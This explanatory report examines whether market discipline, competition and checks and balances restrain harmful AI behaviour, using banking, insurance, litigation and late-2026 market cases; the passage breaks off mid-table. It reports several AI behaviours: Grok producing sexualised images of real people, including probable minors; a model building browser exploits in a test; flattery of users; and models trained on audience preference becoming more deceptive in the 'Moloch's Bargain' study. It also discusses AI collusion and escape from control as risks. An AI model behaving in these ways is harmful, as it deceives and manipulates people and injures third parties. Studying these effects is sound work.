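# Does competition among AI developers and systems restrain harmful behaviour?

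## What market discipline, competition and checks and balances mean

Companies and governments in several countries build artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a handful of companies build the most capable ones. People disagree about whether rivalry among these developers makes harmful behaviour rarer. Some expect a world with many developers and many AIs to be safer than one with a single dominant AI, because rivals check one another and customers can leave. Others expect rivals to skimp on safety to avoid falling behind. In this debate, "competition" often refers to three separate restraints: market discipline, competition in the strict sense, and checks and balances. They work through different people, and any of them can be present without the others.

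In this report, a developer is a company or state project that builds AI models, and an AI system is a deployed model or agent. The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time and the developers that build them.

### Three restraints

Market discipline is the pressure a firm faces when customers, investors, insurers or claimants make it pay for harm or risk. The firm may lose a contract, pay more interest on a loan or have to pay damages in court. This works only if someone outside the firm sees the harm or risk and can make the firm pay for it.

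Competition is rivalry for customers, for capital or to be first. Firms compete on whatever that rivalry rewards, such as reliability if buyers pay for it, or speed if there is a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from developing or releasing a product before rivals do. In a race to the bottom, each rival lowers its safety standards because the others have done so or may do so. In a race to the top, rivals raise their standards to match or outdo one another. Competition can take either form, so we can't tell which way standards will move just from knowing that developers compete. A common rule is a limit on speed or risk that binds every developer at once. It stops them from competing on what it limits and leaves them free to compete on the rest.

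Under checks and balances, several independent powers each have the means and the motive to expose or resist the others. This does not depend on anyone buying or selling anything.

Market discipline, competition, and checks and balances are distinct, as two everyday cases show. The only railway company in a region has no competitors, but it still faces market discipline because its insurer can raise the premium after a derailment and injured passengers can sue. Thirty restaurants on a street that live off passing tourists compete fiercely but face almost no market discipline. Diners cannot see the kitchens and will never come back, so a cook gains nothing by spending money on hygiene. The restaurants also do not check one another, because although any of them might gladly expose a dirty kitchen next door, none has the right to inspect it.

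### Discipline and competition in banking

The term "market discipline" is most common in banking. A bank lends out money that it has borrowed from depositors and from investors who buy its bonds. The bank's owners keep the profit if its risky loans are repaid, but depositors and bondholders may lose their money if the loans fail. They therefore have a reason to watch the bank, and to demand higher interest or withdraw their money when it takes more risk. George J. Benston, a professor of finance at Emory University, argued that uninsured depositors monitor banks effectively. He also thought highly of the holders of subordinated debt, the bonds that a failed bank repays only after its other debts. But he expected the authorities to bail out uninsured depositors at large banks, and depositors who count on a rescue have little reason to monitor their bank.

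*Stealing Deposits*, a study of early twentieth-century banks, found that depositors had strictly disciplined uninsured banks, and that deposit insurance removed this discipline and so raised risk in the banking system. An expected rescue seems to have a similar effect, even without formal insurance. Jacewitz and Pogach (2011), in *Deposit Rate Advantages at the Largest Banks*, compared the interest rates offered at American bank branches. In 2007–2008 the largest banks paid a risk premium 0.39 percentage points lower than other banks, after controlling for common measures of risk. This is consistent with depositors believing that the government would not let those banks fail.

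Investors do not always push towards caution, either. Hughes, Mester and Moon examined publicly traded American bank holding companies in 2007 and 2013 and found evidence that the market rewarded risk-taking at some of the largest. They call this market discipline too, but under the narrower definition above it is only pressure from investors, because nobody is penalising the bank for its risk.

The classic argument about how competition affects bank risk is Keeley (1990), *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*. The American system insured deposits at a fixed rate, so a bank that took more risk paid no more for its insurance. That should have encouraged recklessness from the start, yet the system worked remarkably well for most of fifty years, until major problems appeared in the early 1980s. Keeley explains this by charter value, which is what the right to operate as a bank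 is worth to its owners. A bank sheltered from competition can expect years of good profits, and it loses them all if it fails. Competition reduces those profits, so the owners have less to lose by taking risks.

A simple sum, much cruder than Keeley's own analysis, shows the logic. Suppose a gamble brings the owners an extra profit g if it succeeds. With probability q it fails, the bank closes, the insurer repays the depositors, and the owners lose the charter value V. Leaving aside the owners' own capital, the gamble pays when

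(1 − q) × g > q × V.

If q is 10% and g is $10 million, the left side is $9 million. With a charter worth $200 million, the right side is $20 million, and the owners hold back. If competition reduces the charter's value, V, to $50 million, the right side falls to $5 million, and they gamble. Market discipline reduces g, because depositors who stood to lose money would demand more interest from a gambling bank. If they cut g to $4 million, the left side falls to $3.6 million, and even the owners of the $50 million charter hold back. On this reasoning, competition is harmful where market discipline is weak.

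Keeley tested the hypothesis on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, a sample described in the working-paper version, Keeley (1988). In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) judged that the claim that competition makes banks riskier had influenced regulators and central bankers but was much less secure than its reputation. They called the empirical evidence "mixed" and showed that, in theory, competition could instead make banks safer, because banks also compete for borrowers. A bank with few rivals can charge high interest on its loans, which leaves borrowers with less of the gain from a sound project and gives them more reason to try a risky one. More of the loans then go bad. Competition lowers the rates and makes the borrowers safer. Keeley's argument concerns the risks that banks choose, while Boyd and de Nicoló's concerns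 the risks that borrowers choose, so both mechanisms can operate at once, and only data can settle which is stronger.

*Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová, 2015) pooled 598 estimates from 31 studies, controlled for 35 aspects of study design, and found little connection between competition and stability. The results varied systematically with how researchers defined the two terms. An average near zero can also hide opposite effects in different places. Across countries, competition does appear to raise risk-taking more where deposit insurance is more generous, as the sum above would suggest. The banking evidence therefore supports no general rule that competition makes firms either reckless or careful. The evidence that creditors restrain a bank when their own money is at stake is considerably firmer.

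### Madison's two conditions

The idea of checks and balances comes from constitutional thought. James Madison famously described it in *Federalist 51* (1788), an essay supporting the proposed American constitution. He discussed how to keep the legislature, the executive and the courts from taking over one another's powers.

One condition is independence, so the members of each department should depend as little as possible on the others for their pay. Madison thought that if judges relied on the legislature for their salaries, their independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal". The other condition is opposed motives and the power to act on them. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and that each department needs the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist encroachment by the others.

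Either condition can fail in AI. Two AI systems that learned from the same data may share a blind spot, and then one will miss the other's mistake. This is correlated failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a flaw or a cause, and it can happen without ill will. The condition about motives fails through collusion, in which parties who were meant to compete or check one another cooperate at others' expense.

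Commercial rivalry only partly meets Madison's conditions. It can give developers a motive to expose one another's faults, since a developer may win customers when the public learns of a competitor's fault, but it does not give them the means, because they cannot normally inspect one another's unreleased models or internal tests. The motive is also unreliable, because when a rival's misconduct attracts customers, a firm may gain more by copying it than by exposing it.

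### Rival developers and rival AI systems

Rivalry between developers is easy to confuse with rivalry between AI systems because a developer and its product usually share a brand. But competition for customers between two companies gives their AI systems no motive to expose each other unless training or instructions supply one. Conversely, a single developer can build two systems and set one to monitor the other.

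The terms "multipolar" and "unipolar", borrowed from international politics, need the same care. In a multipolar world, several developers or AI systems have comparable power. In a unipolar world, one developer or AI system is far more powerful than the rest. A world can be multipolar in developers but nearly unipolar in systems, for example if ten companies compete hard for customers with products built on the same underlying model. Conversely, one dominant developer could run several distinct systems of similar ability. People disagree about which arrangement is more stable, and they do not always say whether they are counting developers or systems.

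### Four kinds of harm

How much these restraints can do depends on who suffers a harm and who can see it. The harms from AI fall into four kinds on that basis.

Buyers notice some harms, such as a coding agent deleting their files or a model inventing a legal precedent that a judge then catches. Customers have the best chance of imposing discipline over these harms, because the person with the complaint also pays the bill and can stop paying it.

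Buyers overlook other harms or even like them. A user who knows nothing about a subject may be unable to tell a wrong answer from a right one. Flattery is a harder case, since a user may prefer and keep using an AI system that praises a bad business plan. Being free to leave does not protect customers who are content, and rivals may have good commercial reasons to behave the same way.

Economists call a harm or benefit to people other than the buyer and seller an externality. A controlled test by the research group Epoch AI shows how such a harm might arise. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. A criminal who ordered such work would be satisfied with it, but the victims would have no contract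 to cancel and would need a court, a regulator or some other power to act for them.

The last kind is a catastrophe that also harms the competing developers, such as an engineered pandemic or a powerful AI system escaping human control. Because a developer would suffer too, it has some reason to be careful that an ordinary polluter lacks. But it would bear only part of the loss, and its own care does not protect it from a careless competitor. Penalties after the event are of little use because the damage could far exceed the developer's assets and, in the worst case, no one would survive to enforce them.

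One behaviour can cause more than one kind of harm. For example, flattery that pleases an investor may also ruin the investor's employees. This report groups harms by who bears them and who sees them, regardless of the technical fault that caused them.

### The market in late 2026

By late 2026 several developers compete at the top of the market, and the lead changes hands within weeks. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models and combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A day later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 11 November Anthropic led again, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 65 on the same index (O’Shei, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but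 runs at batch speed*, 2026). Within days Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which scored 61 and came third behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

The order also depends on the test. No model led all nine evaluations in the October index, and five developers, including Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each had the top model on at least one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models hold the top two places on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law.

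Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail these companies' models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of four months for the period since January 2026.

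Open-weight models are further behind in some fields, including cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 was the strongest of them (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader also widened from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it relied on private test sets or held-out answers. Some open-weight models may have done well on the older public tests because their training data contained the questions, though the new index also has harder scientific tasks, which account for part of the change. All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. As Raschka points out, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case open-weight models are further behind than the dates suggest.

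## How customers, investors, insurers and courts penalise harm

Several developers are close together at the top of the market, so a dissatisfied customer can switch to another. Whether this makes a developer more careful depends on a chain of five premises. The same chain applies to a developer's investors and insurers, and to the people who sue it.

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone can trace it to a particular developer.
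3. Customers, investors, insurers or claimants can make that developer pay, by leaving, charging more or winning in court.
4. The developer expects to lose more from the harm than it would spend on preventing it.
5. The developer responds by preventing the harm, and does not simply hide it, deny it or pay up and carry on.

Harm can go unnoticed, untraced or unpunished, and together these gaps can greatly reduce what a developer pays. Suppose people notice 80% of the harm a product does, trace half of that to the developer, and make the developer pay for half of what they trace. The developer then pays for 20% of the harm (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the product does $100 million of damage, the developer loses $20 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $30 million on prevention. A court could correct for this by awarding five times the damage in the cases it hears, but it would have to know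 how many cases never reached it.

The chain tends to break in a different place for each of the four kinds of harm.

| Premise | Harm that buyers notice | Harm that buyers overlook or like | Harm to outsiders | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Usually at once | Late, or only a third person such as a parent does | The victims do, if they know AI was involved | Only as a risk, before the event |
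| Someone traces it | Yes, the buyer knows whose product it is | Hard when the effect builds up slowly | Often impossible if the user was anonymous | Uncertain |
| Someone can make the developer pay | Customers leave | Customers stay, but families may sue | Victims need a court or a regulator | Insurers and investors could charge for the risk; courts may come too late |
| The loss exceeds the cost of prevention | Often | Seldom without a lawsuit | Only if awards or fines are large | Only up to the value of the firm |
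| The developer responds | Usually, since the repair also helps sales | Reluctantly, since the repair may lose users | Mostly under legal or public pressure | Only if it acts in advance |

The difficulty of tracing harm to its source is a serious obstacle to penalising developers for harm to outsiders. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026 in which an AI system had contributed to harm. For 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of deliberate misuse, about 45%, the records name no provider or deployer of the system. Someone who loses money to a faked video call and cannot find out whose model produced it cannot sue or boycott its developer.

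Victims may have no way to penalise a company even when they know it caused the harm. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The outlets knew Google was responsible, but they were not paying it for those readers, so they could not respond by cancelling a purchase.

### When the damage is larger than the firm

The fourth premise fails for a catastrophe even if the victims notice the harm, trace it to the company responsible and win in court. This is because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, and limited liability protects its shareholders' other property.

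Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of doing $1,000 billion of harm. The expected harm to society is 1% × $1,000 billion, or $10 billion. The developer can lose at most its whole value, so its expected loss is no more than 1% × $500 billion, or $5 billion. Suppose also that a precaution costing $7 billion would remove the risk. Society would gain $3 billion from the precaution, but the developer would be at least $2 billion worse off, so it would not buy the precaution if it considered only its own money.

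More generally, if p is the chance of the disaster, H the harm and W the value of the firm, society should be willing to spend up to p × H to remove the risk. The developer will spend only up to p times the smaller of H and W. Liability still helps, because the developer would buy the same precaution if it cost $4 billion. But once the harm exceeds W, larger damages awards do not help. If there is only an even chance that a court will hold the developer responsible, the most it will spend drops to $2.5 billion. A start-up worth $10 billion would spend at most $100 million to avoid the same disaster.

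The same logic underlies Keeley's argument that bank owners take more risk when they have less to lose. If competition reduces AI developers' expected profits, and therefore the value of their firms, it also weakens the deterrent effect of liability. Because a firm can't lose more than it is worth, liability is also limited in how well it can discourage developers from releasing models too early. This calculation leaves out the developer's own interest in surviving, which would presumably raise the amount it is willing to spend on preventing harm.

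### Insurers

Insurance could in principle close the gap. If the law required the developer in the example to buy insurance for the full $1,000 billion, an insurer that merely broke even would charge $10 billion without the precaution and nothing with it. The developer would then have reason to spend the $7 billion on the precaution. This would work only if insurers had $1,000 billion to pay out and could check that the precaution was in place.

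In 2026 American insurers were mostly moving away from covering AI risks. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which many insurers base their policies. In January it introduced optional exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which businesses commonly buy to cover claims for injury and damage. The law firm Fenwick explains that one exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the broad definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, such as text, images and code.

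By July, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO exclusions, according to a lawyer cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Her firm, Lathrop GPM, describes "absolute" exclusions, which remove all cover where a loss involves the use or development of AI. But directors' and officers' insurance may still cover claims that a company overstated what its AI could do, and cyber insurance may cover some privacy claims and lost business, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

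An insurer that charges a premium for a risk has a reason to ask about safeguards and can reward customers who adopt them. Excluding the risk removes that incentive and leaves the loss with the business that uses the AI. That business may become more careful about what it buys, or it may not read the new clause. These policies are mostly for ordinary businesses, so their effect on frontier developers is indirect.

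Insurance may become a stronger restraint on harm. Insurers first covered cyberattacks by accident under older policies, then excluded them, and later sold separate cyber insurance. Fenwick thinks AI is following a similar path. Some insurers already offer explicit AI cover, though exclusions are more common. An insurer that sells such cover has to price it, and a developer's or user's safeguards then start to matter.

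### Courts

Courts can act for people who can't switch to another product. Several of the best-known cases concern teenagers who were fond of the product that allegedly harmed them. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of them. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025. That autumn the company said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations, and in January 2026 it and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged part in his suicide, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month.

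In this case every step in the chain worked, but only after deaths, and because parents noticed harm their children would not have complained about. The lawsuits were not solely responsible for the result, since American legislators were also pressing chatbot companies about children at the time.

Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to a proposed settlement of up to $17 billion over ten years with 51 attorneys general, who alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to make children use them compulsively. The case concerned social media, not chatbots, and Meta did not have to admit wrongdoing, but a developer whose product keeps children talking for hours has reason to take note. Even the maximum settlement, which averages $1.7 billion a year, is less than 1% of Meta's annual revenue. If the disputed features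 bring in more than that, a company could rationally pay and continue as before.

Companies sometimes change their products. Meta switched off face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. Cruise, a robotaxi company, recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Allmendinger and colleagues, who give both examples, attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. But *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of responses to AI incidents, also includes companies that publicly deny responsibility or deliberately delay acknowledging the problem.

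### Investors

Investors can punish a company within minutes by selling its shares. Researchers measure this with event studies, which compare the share price after an event with the price they would have expected without it.

Airlines are a useful comparison because crashes meet the first two premises well. Crashes are widely reported, and official investigators publish the cause. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that shareholders lost money after serious crashes, but much less than the crashes cost society. They found only weak evidence that passengers stayed away. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, separated crashes by fault and found a clear fall in the share price only where the airline was to blame. So investors can take fault into account when they are told who was to blame, but most AI incidents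 have no comparable investigation.

There is little evidence about AI itself. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang's *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) studied five American financial firms that had AI incidents and found an average loss of 21.04% relative to expected returns. That is far more than the airline studies would lead one to expect, and with only five firms, a single collapse could account for most of it. Because the firms were all financial companies, the result is also weak evidence of how investors would treat OpenAI or Google.

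Company filings provide a larger body of evidence. Companies registered with America's Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they face liability if they mislead. A type of harm that threatens to cost a company a lot of money ought therefore to appear in its filings. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the filings of the companies involved, before and after each incident. In half the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after the incident.

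Filings omitted the relevant type of risk for 78% of incidents that harmed society at large, compared with 41% of those that harmed individuals or organisations. They covered it for 67% of system failures, such as false output and security holes, but for only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to news media and concentration of power. This roughly fits the chain of premises, since harms spread across the public rarely give any one person a claim.

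This evidence is indirect, because filings show what companies chose to disclose, not what the harm cost them. Some of the undisclosed risks may have been expensive. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72, perhaps because one incident has little effect on the accounts of companies that large. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

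Disclosure is much better than it was: the share of incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Social system harms are the exception, as companies still left out 96% of those from 2024 onwards. Companies also don't usually say more after an incident. Of the 845 incidents whose risk type companies disclosed both before and after the event, 45% led to no change in the relevant passage and 44% led only to vague revisions.

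### Customers who can leave

Ordinary users can easily switch AI assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 people and found that they routinely used two or three assistants, which suggests that switching is little trouble for them. Of the 14 who had made Claude their main assistant after using another, 11 came from ChatGPT. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with a market in which people can try a rival in a few minutes.

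Businesses find it harder to switch because they build coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex into their software pipelines, with permissions and settings that they would have to redo elsewhere. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that these obstacles slow switching but don't prevent it. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models and saved several million dollars. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American developers had only 23% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, although their total use was still growing. OpenRouter's users are probably more willing than most to switch.

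Lindy left for a lower price. In principle, businesses are also well placed to demand safety, because they can test a model before they buy it and write security requirements into the contract. Outsiders can't easily tell how often these requirements decide a sale, since the contracts are usually confidential. The ability to leave does not in itself favour safety, because customers can use it to punish a developer for carelessness, for high prices, or for refusing to do something they want.

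### The Grok image scandal

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which also posts on his social network X. Around New Year 2026, users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the resulting images publicly. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) estimates that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, including about 23,000 that probably depicted minors.

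The first two premises clearly held, since anyone on X could see the images and Grok's own account had posted them. But the customers were the people asking for the images, and use went up. According to figures in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, Grok produced about 300,000 images in the nine days before a post by Musk and nearly 600,000 a day after it, roughly eighteen times the earlier daily rate. On 6 January X's head of product celebrated the "highest engagement days on X", without mentioning Grok.

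xAI first responded by restricting Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, records that critics found this "insulting" and "not effective". It turned an abused feature into something that people had to pay for. Stronger limits followed within days. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) had found that about half of a sample of 20,000 Grok images from late December showed people, mostly women, in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the figure was below 10% on X. Grok's own website and app, however, could still produce far more explicit images.

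There is little sign that customers punished xAI in the short run. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that Grok had reached 15.2% of the chatbot app market, its highest share yet, up from 1.6% a year earlier. Much of that growth must have come before the scandal, so it does not show that the scandal helped xAI's business. The American Bazaar, citing the data company Sensor Tower, put Grok's share of the worldwide market at less than 5% at the end of May. The two figures cover different markets, so they do not show a decline.

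The effect on revenue is less clear than the effect on use. The most obvious financial threat came from governments. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that the European Commission could fine X up to 6% of its annual revenue. The victims had no subscription to cancel, and those who wanted to sue might have to use a court of Musk's choosing if they had asked Grok to delete an image. Public outrage and the prospect of official action are much more likely than lost customers to explain why xAI changed its policy.

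### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, or Pentagon, is an example of a large customer penalising restraint. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon under terms that prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept that wording, according to the court's opinion as recounted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on the 26th.

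Anthropic lost the contract the next day. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) values the work at up to $200 million. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use and surveillance. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic for saying no because OpenAI was ready to replace it.

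The penalty went well beyond one contract. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. After the first court rulings that spring, MeriTalk explained that defence contractors could no longer use Claude for Pentagon work but could still use it elsewhere.

Anthropic challenged the government's decision to designate it a risk in two courts, because the government had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was unlawful. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she also noted the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk.

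On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, and held that the law did not require hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, denying that the law was aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling remained in effect.

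The appeal ruling matters to other developers too. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association, warns that it could give the government a way to coerce suppliers. A developer that wants to limit military use of its model now has to consider that it could lose its business with defence contractors. But the ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree.

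### Did consumers switch to Claude?

Some consumers punished OpenAI for accepting a deal with the Pentagon, which punished Anthropic for refusing one. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives daily estimates from Sensor Tower. American uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher on Saturday 28 February than the day before. Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, when Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. On 2 March, Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

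The widely quoted 295% rise in ChatGPT deletions overstates the boycott. It is a change from one day to the next in a number that is normally small. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% that Saturday, but by Sunday they were only 2% below the previous week. Its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

The effect outlasted the weekend. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) dates the peak in uninstalls to the week of 9–15 March, when they were about 200% above average. It says that many of those who left appeared to switch to Claude. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that Claude's share of the American chatbot app market rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% to 38.1%. Sensor Tower, which counts websites as well as apps, still put Claude at nearly 14% of the American market in May. So Claude kept its new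 users, or replaced them, for at least three months.

It is unclear how many of these users came because of the Pentagon. Claude had already risen from 124th in Apple's American app store on 28 January to the top ten on 13 February, after Super Bowl advertisements that played on OpenAI's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT, 9to5Mac reported. Anthropic had also recently made it easier for new users to import what another chatbot remembered about them. Users leaving ChatGPT cannot explain all of the change, because Claude's share rose by 11.6 percentage points while ChatGPT's fell by 7.2. Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor at the University of Maryland's Smith School (2026), thinks the boycott also drew new people to AI assistants.

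I would not dismiss it, all the same, and neither did OpenAI.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement of its Pentagon contract. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that he also said he would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. Most people who deleted ChatGPT were protesting on behalf of others, which customers seldom do in large numbers. They could do it here because the deal was front-page news and a rival app was free to download.

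## When buyers reward harmful behaviour

Customers usually leave because a rival offers more of what they want, not in protest like the people who deleted ChatGPT. What they want may be bad for other people or for themselves, in which case competition can increase harm even though every customer is free to leave.

Buyers can favour harmful products for two reasons. They may understand the product and like it because the harm falls on other people, as when a passenger asks a taxi driver to speed to the airport. Or they may misjudge what they are buying, and choose the product with the most misleading advert or the adviser who flatters them most. Either way, a careful firm loses business to a less careful one and can win it back by becoming less careful too.

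### Emissions tests in New York

Car inspections provide some of the best field evidence. New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete by charging less. They deal with the car's owner, not the other people who breathe its exhaust, and they hope to win the owner's repair business, which can be worth more than $2,000 a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

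For each garage, Bennett and colleagues counted the other garages within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. Each additional one raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points, or by 0.09 after they controlled for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only about 7% of cars fail, so with one more rival nearby, a garage passes about one in every hundred cars that should have failed (0.07 ÷ 7 = 1%). The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until about the sixth.

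Competition for customers seems to explain why garages that stand close together pass more cars, rather than some innocent reason such as learning repair methods from one another. Some garages, including those of police departments and universities, test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages. Rivals also raised the pass rate of cars built before 2001 but had almost no effect on newer ones. For the older cars, the rules tolerated more missing data from the car's computer, which made it easier for a mechanic to wipe a fault before the test. New garages, which badly need customers, responded about four times as strongly to rivals as established garages did.

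Rivals also had no detectable effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. This is awkward for the argument that customers discipline firms by leaving, because here the threat of leaving made garages more lenient. People who asked Grok to undress strangers in images were in much the same position as owners of high-polluting cars. The result for newer cars is more encouraging, because a test that was harder to fake largely eliminated the effect of rivalry without reducing the number of rivals.

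### "Moloch's Bargain"

The car owners knew they wanted leniency, but buyers can also reward deception without realising it. An AI model may learn to deceive if its developer trains it on what audiences prefer. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The title alludes to a Scott Alexander essay in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value to keep up.

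El and Zou simulated three markets. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each market had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies. Each member read two versions of a message, wrote thoughts about them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on these reactions using two methods.

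Rejection fine-tuning keeps the version that most of the audience chose, together with the reasoning that the model wrote before it, and discards the other. If a is the item and m is the winning text, training minimises the average of

L = −log π(m | a),

where π(m | a) is the probability that the model assigns to that text. This makes similar texts more likely in future. Text feedback also trains the model to predict the thoughts t₁ to t₂₀ of the whole audience, by minimising the average of

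L − Σ log π(tᵢ | a, both versions).

With text feedback, the model learns something about why a message won, and not only which one did.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for harm. El and Zou reviewed 100 of its judgments by hand and mostly agreed with them, although GPT-4o had missed some encouragement of unsafe behaviour. The table gives their results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's 55.9% of the time.

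| Market | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Share of messages with each harm, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%; populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%; populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
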